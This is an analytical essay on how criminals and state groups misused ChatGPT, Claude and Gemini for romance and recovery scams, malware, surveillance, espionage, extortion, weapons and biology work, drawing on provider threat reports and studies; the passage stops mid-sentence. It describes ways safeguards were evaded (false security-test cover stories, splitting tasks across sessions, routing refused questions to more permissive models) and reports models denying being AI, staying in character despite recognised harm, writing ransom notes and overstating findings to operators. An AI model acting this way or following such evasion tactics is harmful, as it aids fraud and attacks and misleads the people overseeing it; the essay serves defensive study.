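They used ChatGPT to write adverts for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service, and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

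On Telegram, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the flirtation and invited the target to join a dating platform. The platform showed him supposedly available women and AI-written congratulations to clients who didn't exist. A "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of "tasks". Each task required a larger payment than the last, such as for a VIP card or a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill". Once he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

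The group also used ChatGPT for office work. The model translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, helped update the website and analysed the accounts. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The model also produced daily reports that listed each victim, the assigned staff and the amount the scammers hoped to take in the "kill".

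OpenAI doesn't mention a jailbreak in this case or say how often ChatGPT refused. As with the Chinese police reports, the model seems to have had enough information to refuse some requests, such as those for the daily "kill" reports, but answered anyway.

OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and workers reporting to a demanding boss have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also thinks the targeted adverts did much to attract victims, so ChatGPT doesn't account for everything the scammers earned.

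### Lawyers for people who had already lost money

"False Witness", a second operation in the February report, targeted people already robbed by other scammers. The group, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as at least six law firms offering to recover stolen money. It set up a website imitating the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose complaint button led to a Telegram account run by an impostor.

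In messages drafted with ChatGPT, the supposed lawyers said that the International Criminal Court supervised them and that they would charge nothing until the client had recovered everything. They then asked for money in advance, including consultation fees, deposits to activate an account and a 15% "service fee".

The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Some also used it to forge attorney registration records and New York State Bar Association membership cards, which real lawyers wouldn't ask a chatbot to make. They also had it write confidentiality agreements, which lawyers routinely draft, to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

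The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings, which are independent evidence that the scam reached people but not of how much they paid. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. Nobody has worked out how much of that went to this group, or to any group that used AI.

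### Inside the compounds

People who have escaped scam compounds describe similar uses. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan named Duncan Okindo recalls four months of forced labour in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar near the Thai border. Many of the hundreds of workers in his room used the free version of ChatGPT. He posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer and had to persuade at least two American estate agents a day to deposit money in a fake investment. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he copied the question into ChatGPT and used its answer.

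Okindo's bosses beat workers who missed their targets and gave them electric shocks. Reuters couldn't verify his whole account, but a charity that helped rescue him confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from such compounds. His story also matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

The Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man who had to pose as a Singaporean woman called Ella and make each victim fall in love within four days. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, but not how many of them paid.

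He used specialised software built on American AI models. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the security nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined such tools. KT Smart Translation translated conversations in over 100 languages and included a GPT-4-powered role-playing chatbot that users could supply with knowledge of a particular profession. SCRM Champion suggested replies and tracked each target the way a sales team tracks a customer, so that one scammer could pass a victim to another.

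The sellers marketed these products to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and a legitimate exporter could have used most of the features. C4ADS suspects that the developers intended the products for scammers, partly because the developers hid their identities, advertised heavily on Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency. When a scammer uses a chatbot through this kind of software, the model's provider may receive only a request from a software company to translate a sentence.

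At the Associated Press's request, the analytics company TRM Labs traced cryptocurrency payments and found that scammers who bought the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The payments are better evidence of income than the scammers' own messages, but they don't show how much the scammers would have earned without AI. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* adds that OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared their findings.

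The paperwork can also reveal crimes against the workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that combined romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The group's users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

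The most extensive interviews are in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build a romantic or friendly relationship and then steer the victim into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. The study draws on interviews with 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were survivors of trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish text, translate it or draft a reply from a pasted conversation.

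None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff always handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff did the earlier work of finding people and gaining their trust, which Gressel and colleagues think AI could readily take over. That percentage may not hold for the rest of the industry. Insiders said syndicates had not yet automated more of the work because trafficked people still cost less than paying for a model.

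### An experiment in gaining trust

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build trust by itself. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about online relationships and involved chatting with two people on WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that added typing delays and small mistakes to seem human. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. Participants were to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

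On the last day, the AI and the human partner each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007), with one calling it "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study, so the difference in installations is only about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app in the AI's case and a puzzle game in the human's, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their normal work, without the experience or desperation of people in a compound. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can keep up a friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it would outperform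 a professional scammer. Installing a free app is also little indication of whether someone would hand over their savings.

Few participants seem to have become sure they were talking to a machine, though some suspected it at times. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight.

They also set up GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play the same human character and asked each one whether it was AI. All three denied it every time. This took only an ordinary instruction to stay in character, which many people wouldn't call a jailbreak. This failure is easier to fix than the problem of the payment reminder, because the model can answer correctly without inferring anyone's purpose. A provider could require its models to say they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Honest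 companion apps would lose little, since their users already know they are talking to an AI.

Recognising the scam itself is harder. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but 2% of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking a teasing compliment for harassment. The filters judged each message by itself, and these messages contained little except kindness, so such filters may have had nothing to detect.

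### Twenty dating apps

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a real business that automated conversations on a far larger scale. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, nearly two per second. To send that many without AI, the studio would have needed more than 230 workers, each writing one message a minute for 12 hours a day.

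The studio advertised its service as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles users swiped through were Claude personas, and the rest were real people recruited as gig workers. These workers made the apps seem genuine by doing what Claude couldn't, which was to make live video calls and follow users on social media. A smaller model from another company gave the workers three replies to choose from. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app.

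Claude never had to demand money, the most suspicious part of a scam, because the app charged people to keep talking. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, whose characters may also have a name, a past and a reason to avoid video calls. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible "from inside any exchange". To see them, Claude would have needed to know how the studio advertised the app, what users paid and whether they believed they were talking to a person.

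The studio also told Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. Unlike users of a companion app, which might give the same instruction, these users had not chosen the illusion.

In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character, including when the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Missing context doesn't fully explain these cases, though Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. A model trained to act on such evidence of harm could have protected some of the most vulnerable users, even if it couldn't have recognised the business as a fraud.

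Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with other AI companies and with Apple and Google, whose app stores the studio had worked to deceive. It doesn't report how much users spent, so the scale of the operation is much better documented than the victims' losses, which can't be inferred from the number of messages.

### Asking AI to run the whole scam

A newer experiment found that leading models resist carrying out a more complete scam. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt romance scams in a simulated online environment. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they tested 19 models and counted a run as complete when the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. All 21 complete runs used open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Very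 small models weren't capable enough to complete the scam, and safety features stopped the most advanced commercial models.

A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the WhatsApp experiment, in which two leading commercial models of the time complied. The WhatsApp agent only had to be friendly and recommend an app, while these agents had to ask for a bank transfer. The models also differed, and newer ones may refuse more often. A syndicate could still use a commercial model for the friendly conversation and have a person ask for the money, much as scam compounds already leave that request to senior staff.

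A scam operation could also avoid commercial models altogether. Francis and colleagues estimate that a mid-sized open-source model costs over 90% less than human labour. That contradicts the insiders who said trafficked workers were cheaper, but they were referring to paid access to models, at least a year earlier. The estimate comes from a simulation in which most runs failed and nobody lost any money, so a real scam might need more human help and save less.

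### Three checks for every scam

People also use chatbots to protect themselves from scams. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. OpenAI also said that people do this millions of times a month, and that it had seen ChatGPT help somebody recognise the scam in every scam operation in that month's report.

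OpenAI didn't publish its method. Its count of malicious uses presumably includes only those it can recognise, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message is easy to miss, so the true ratio of scam checks to scam uses could be lower. Even if the ratio is three to one, and people check for scams two million times a month, scammers are using ChatGPT for their work about 670,000 times a month.

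The ratio counts uses, and uses differ greatly in what they are worth. ChatGPT reduces total losses only if:

checks × average loss prevented per check > scam uses × average loss added per use

At three checks to one scam use, ChatGPT prevents more loss than it adds only if the average scam use adds less than three times as much loss as the average check prevents. Nobody has published a figure for either amount. A check saves nothing if the person had already decided to ignore the message, as some may have, and people who have fallen in love with a scammer may be among the least likely to check. One advert written with ChatGPT might also reach thousands of people. On the other hand, a single warning could save someone's pension, and a request to translate a dormitory rota probably adds no loss.

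Crime statistics don't show how much AI adds to scam losses. People reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to romance and similar scams in 2025, according to IC3. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the investment fraud losses and $19 million of the romance scam losses, or about 7% and 2%. The FBI believes many victims don't realise that AI was involved. Those who do can't know whether a human scammer would have taken just as much. Many victims also never report their losses. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, but the FTC estimates that the real total was nearly $200 billion.

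## Coding help and technical questions

Hackers mainly need code, which often reveals even less about its purpose than the text scammers mainly need. A backup program finds the documents on a computer, compresses them and sends copies to a server. A program that steals documents does the same without the owner's consent, and that difference doesn't have to appear in the code.

Many other functions have the same double use. Remote-support software and spyware both let someone see another person's screen and control their keyboard. A browser that imports passwords from a rival has to read them where the rival stored them, as does a program that steals passwords. Software companies scramble their code to stop competitors from copying it, and malware authors use the same technique to keep antivirus products from recognising theirs. OpenAI points out that attack and defence often depend on the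 same knowledge and techniques. A tester hired by a company to break into its systems must write much of the same code as a real intruder.

Someone who asks a chatbot for one of these functions can therefore leave out whose computer it will run on. The functions become malware when the user combines them, perhaps with code from other sources, and installs the result on a victim's machine, usually without mentioning either step to the chatbot.

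### Building blocks instead of malware

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to one Russian-speaking developer. The developer was working on a remote-access trojan (malware that lets an intruder control a computer remotely), programs for stealing passwords, and ways to avoid detection. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because it saw evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

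ChatGPT refused a developer's direct requests for malicious code, including exploits, which take advantage of security flaws, and a keylogger, which records what someone types. The developer instead obtained mostly what OpenAI calls "building-block code", such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser, runs a program from memory, or packs files into an archive and sends them elsewhere. OpenAI thinks the developer then assembled the pieces into malware, but it couldn't see what happened outside ChatGPT.

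The refusals may still have helped. To work around them, the developer had to know which pieces to ask for and how they fitted together, and many of the requests showed a deep knowledge of Windows. A beginner might not have known what to try after being refused.

OpenAI describes some of these outputs as "not inherently malicious". That is easier to accept for a script that uploads an archive than for some of the other code the developer worked on, which bypassed Windows security warnings or replaced whatever a user had copied to the clipboard, a trick that can redirect cryptocurrency payments. Security testers sometimes need code like this, so a request for it doesn't prove criminal intent, but it is much more suspicious than a request for help with a backup.

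In a similar earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT help refine Windows malware, debug code in several programming languages and set up the servers that would control infected computers.

In a group of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned, each account seems to have kept to one narrow job, such as converting a Chrome browser extension for Apple's Safari or setting up a private network on a Windows server. The users also generated a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. More worrying requests included help with scripts that extracted saved passwords and with web pages that imitated the "prove you are human" checks on real sites.

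OpenAI doesn't say why the users divided the work this way. They may have wanted to hide the project, or each member of a team may have had an account for their own job. Either way, examining one account at a time would have revealed little about what the group was building.

The activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, in which attackers sent phishing emails to South Korean diplomatic missions and used malware called XenoRAT. It also matched what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI couldn't confirm who was responsible. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware. The case is good evidence that suspicious groups ask for ordinary programming help, but much weaker evidence that the help caused harm.

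### Spyware and surveillance in Iran

Anthropic roughly compares open and disguised requests in its account of GTG-30006, an Iranian operation that built malware and fake web pages to target people inside Iran. The operation used free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Some of its pages offered tools for getting round censorship, and others used the name of an invented Farsi news outlet. It designed the pages to deliver malware only to visitors with Iranian internet addresses.

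Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Web developers routinely build login pages and often need code that shows different pages to visitors from different countries. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the smaller requests, so it's unclear how much splitting the work helped.

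Refusing nine out of ten requests is also less protective than it sounds if a user can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9^10). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again, but free accounts let users keep trying without paying.

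The finished toolkit went far beyond web development. It included a hidden Windows program called SECOMS64, whose keylogger recorded what people typed while using Telegram. The operation also built a screenshot tool disguised as Telegram and tools for copying entire Microsoft 365 mailboxes, including deleted messages. Few legitimate projects need a keylogger that targets Telegram, so either the user hid the purpose of each part well or the safeguards missed something visible in the requests. Anthropic doesn't say which. Anthropic found that the operation used Claude to build and test the tools, not to carry out live attacks.

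A second Iranian case, GTG-34007, involved 16 accounts in two linked units that Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for a case-management system called "Arman". A person's file in Arman had a tab labelled "action" and held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

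The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Its tools included one that matched phone numbers to identities, one that identified anonymous users of a messaging app, and a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-time guide that collected people's identities from social networks.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it didn't refuse many of the requests for surveillance software. The difference is partly understandable, because hospitals, law firms and charities also need software that keeps a file on each person, and much of the code is the same. A request to fix the page that displays a dissident's profile may not reveal the harm the way a request to profile a named dissident does.

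That explanation doesn't cover everything the units obtained, because a national identity phishing page is much easier to recognise as harmful than a database form. Claude also helped one unit analyse 155,216 tweets, in work that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. This was close to the profiling Claude had refused when the users asked for it openly.

Banning an account doesn't disable software the user has already built with it. In another case in the same report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the user's request, part of the system no longer required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the agency runs the platform on its own computers with its own AI models, so the ban could only stop further development.

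### What 832 banned accounts wanted

A few case studies can't show how often malicious users ask for innocent-looking code. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, then matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

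| What the accounts used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

These activities don't sound benign. The first two shares add up to 151.7%, so at least 51.7% of the accounts worked on both malware and ways to avoid defences. Anyone who read all the requests from one of those accounts would have had good reason to be suspicious.

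But the percentages describe whole accounts, not individual permitted outputs. The Russian-speaking developer OpenAI described would count under "developing malware" in a study like this, even though ChatGPT refused to write malware and supplied only parts. Guru and colleagues also define the category broadly, including custom scripts, automated account management and code that stops websites recognising a browser, some of which a marketing company might want.

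The study doesn't record how often Claude refused or whether anyone bypassed a refusal. Some of the 560 accounts may have used jailbreaks, and others may have lied about their purpose, split up the task, or simply asked for help that Claude should have refused. So the 67.3% figure doesn't show how much of the malware work required a jailbreak, but it does show that most of these users were trying to build something hard to call benign.

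The sample is probably more openly malicious than misuse in general, because Anthropic included only accounts that it had caught and could describe in enough detail to match to the catalogue. Someone who asked a few routine programming questions and assembled the malware elsewhere would be unlikely to appear. The study is also weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots than its size suggests, because 80% of the users misused Claude Code, a programming tool that can edit files and run commands.

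Most users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but these tended to be the most dangerous, averaging 56.4 on Anthropic's 0-to-100 risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used was a much weaker guide to risk. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which scored 100.

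The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic calculates the score by addition:

Risk score = threat posed by the user + AI's contribution + actual or potential impact

Because Anthropic adds the three parts of the score, it can flag working malware before anyone has used it. Multiplying them could have given an account with no known victim a score of zero. But with addition, a higher score isn't evidence of a successful attack, so the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

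Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found a shift towards live operations, such as looking up the user accounts on a system, which became 8.9% more common, while developing tools became 12% less common. But the most popular techniques changed little, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. A modest change in behaviour could have moved many accounts just over the line between low and medium risk, making the rise look larger than the change in behaviour.

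### Questions with public answers

Attackers also ask chatbots for facts. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. According to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), the truck held 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of pyrotechnic material.

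Police said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer". He said this was the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device".

The police also released slides of more pointed questions. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) reports that some were about explosives and how to set them off, and others were about where to buy guns, explosive material and fireworks legally along his route. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. When The Verge tried the questions, ChatGPT still answered them. Neither the police nor OpenAI mentioned a jailbreak.

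The sheriff's description went further than the published evidence. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the public knew roughly what Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT but not what answers he had received. Investigators were also unsure what had caused the explosion, though they thought the flash from his gun might have set it off. Livelsberger, a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, probably knew more about weapons than most ChatGPT users. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was concerning.

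OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because public information can still be hard to find, combine or understand, and a chatbot reduces that effort. It saves little effort on a question about firework laws, and a refusal would mostly inconvenience people planning a celebration. Detailed advice on setting off explosives has far fewer honest uses, and OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches models to leave out that kind of detail.

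### Old techniques at greater speed

In October 2025, OpenAI judged its hacking cases largely by whether the users had gained something new. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the Russian-speaking developer, the Korean-language group or the users in "Phish and Scripts" a capability they couldn't have obtained from public sources.

A test that counts only new capabilities is demanding and misses much of what a hacker might gain. A programmer who finishes a month's work in a day has no new capability but can attack far more people. Anthropic's measure of uplift would include that gain.

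By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting large gains of this kind. It said none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The intruders used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as others had before AI, but they used AI to do work that once required a team. Some breaches took only two or three hours. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, worked alone against 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected.

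The statement about novelty also needs a qualification, because GTG-50029 broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described its first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed was developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack.

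Google didn't think its own model, Gemini, was involved, but it inferred that AI had helped because the code contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. The exploit got past a second login check but still required a valid password. Finding a new flaw isn't the same as inventing a new kind of attack, but it matters because defenders can't repair a flaw they don't know about. OpenAI's conclusion may have been right for the cases it examined in 2025, but it no longer described hacking with AI in general.

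In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Google had found both criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and expand their attacks. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan acknowledges that attackers use AI to develop malware faster and run larger operations, and that they don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

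The findings differ partly because the users were doing different things. In OpenAI's Russian-speaking case, ChatGPT wrote code for the developer to run elsewhere. In many of Anthropic's 2026 cases, AI agents ran the commands themselves, using newer models. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and had no matching attacks without AI for comparison, so it's unclear how many hours AI saved even in a breach that took only three. More automation doesn't necessarily mean more damage either, since Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

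The change also affects how much evidence a model has of its user's purpose. A request for one function may not contain any information about where the code will run, whereas an agent working inside a company's network may come across the company's name, its employees' passwords and its customers' data. These are much stronger evidence of an intrusion, although an agent helping a hired security tester would come across them too.

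Attackers exploit the similarity between their requests and those of legitimate security workers. Google reported that a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group searched for flaws in routers and other devices. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking", but it could equally be described as lying about the purpose of the request, since a real auditor might introduce the work in much the same way.

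## What the gravest cases relied on

One serious break-in can do more harm than thousands of drafted emails. If jailbreaks are rare but play a part in the worst incidents, an accurate count showing that most misuse is mundane could still mislead anyone deciding how much effort to put into refusals. This objection is strong because providers build their strictest safeguards for fields such as weapons and hacking, where people seeking dangerous help have the most reason to defeat them.

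### An espionage campaign and the word "jailbreak"

GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage, targeted about 30 organisations in 2025, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

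Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

To get Claude to cooperate, the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

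Anthropic described this method in two ways. Its public post says the attackers persuaded Claude by "jailbreaking it, effectively tricking it to bypass its guardrails". Its full report never uses the word "jailbreak" and instead refers to role-play and "social engineering". The MITRE ATT&CK entry on the same events is closer to the post, saying that the operators used prompts and personas "to bypass AI guardrails".

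The number of jailbreaks a researcher counts depends on how they define the word. The post's usage includes an operation that scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. A narrower definition, limited to techniques aimed at the refusal itself, would exclude that operation because it relied on stating a false purpose and splitting up the task.

Either definition is defensible, but it has to apply to minor cases too. If telling Claude a false story about a security test is a jailbreak, so is telling a chatbot that a phishing email is for staff training. Using the broad definition for espionage and the narrow one for email fraud would make jailbreaks look rarer and more dangerous than using either one consistently.

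Checking a user's story would do more good than training the model to resist strange prompts. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use requests through a programme that verifies security workers. Its most capable models also block some requests outright, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft.

### Extortion under a similar cover story

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an earlier hacker, labelled GTG-2002, who gave Claude a similar cover story. The hacker used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it, and may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the hacker claimed to be testing network security under official contracts.

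That story could explain why someone wanted to scan a network or try passwords, but a company that hires someone to break into its network wouldn't ask them to work out a ransom. Claude went on to analyse the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes with payment deadlines that appeared on the victims' computers. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

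Some of these requests revealed their purpose, as the daily "kill" reports did in the Cambodian dating scam. Claude could have refused to write the ransom notes without turning away honest security testers. The criminal would still have had the data and could have written the notes without Claude, but would have lost its help tailoring threats to each victim.

The case may also have involved a jailbreak in the narrow sense. According to one line of a simulated session summary that Anthropic published as an illustration, the actor "bypassed safety measures and disabled confirmations". The line doesn't explain how, and disabling confirmations may just mean letting Claude Code run commands without asking permission each time.

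Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. Within weeks, the company detected GTG-1002, which had used a similar cover story. Exposing a false purpose in one case doesn't help a provider reliably recognise it in the next, because real security testers give the same explanation.

### Guidance software for a rocket

In one of the weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, safeguards stopped a good deal of the work. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code for steering and stabilising the weapons, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

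Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic says these were among a variety of tactics the group used, so some of the others may have been jailbreaks in the narrow sense. This case, the espionage campaign and the extortion campaign were all jailbreaks under the broad definition, but none was clearly a jailbreak under the narrow one.

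The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced an operational weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that work offline.

The value of the blocks depends on which requests they stopped. A fraudster who gets one usable email after nine refusals may have everything he needs, whereas a guided rocket fails if any essential part is missing. Refusing to help with one essential part could delay the whole project, unless the engineers can make it themselves or get it elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say which requests it blocked or how much time the group lost. The group already had expertise and hardware, so it could probably manage without the blocked help better than a beginner could.

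Three other users or groups in the report also worked on weapons software:

- A Russian team built software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval.
- A user in China built a program for planning attacks on air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
- Another user in China, who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system.

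Anthropic says these users also divided their work to hide what they were building. That may explain why Claude helped them get drones to share information, which civilian drones also need to do. It explains less well why Claude helped with software that chooses a human target and orders a detonation. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers intended to better detect weapons development and high-yield explosives, so some of this help may have come from gaps in its safeguards that it could close.

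### Biology requests that Claude blocked or allowed

Anthropic guards some areas of biology especially strictly, so its biology cases are a good test of strong safeguards. The cases don't prove harm, and Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended to hurt anyone.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange associated with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. After the block, Anthropic investigated where the request had come from.

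The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. To keep customers happy, the platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. The developers then had Claude write much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, describing the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

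The classifier's block didn't stop the research. Claude later helped edit some of the project's results, in documents that emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. Anthropic doesn't say how useful the competitor's answers were, so readers can't tell how much the block slowed the project.

A second researcher used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have.

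The researcher got that help without having to defeat the classifiers, because the weaker models had less protection. This is reasonable if those models can't contribute much to dangerous research. But Anthropic made that judgement about its own products, and the arrangement protects people only while less guarded models, including those from other companies, remain too weak to help.

In the other three cases, the classifiers allowed most of the work:

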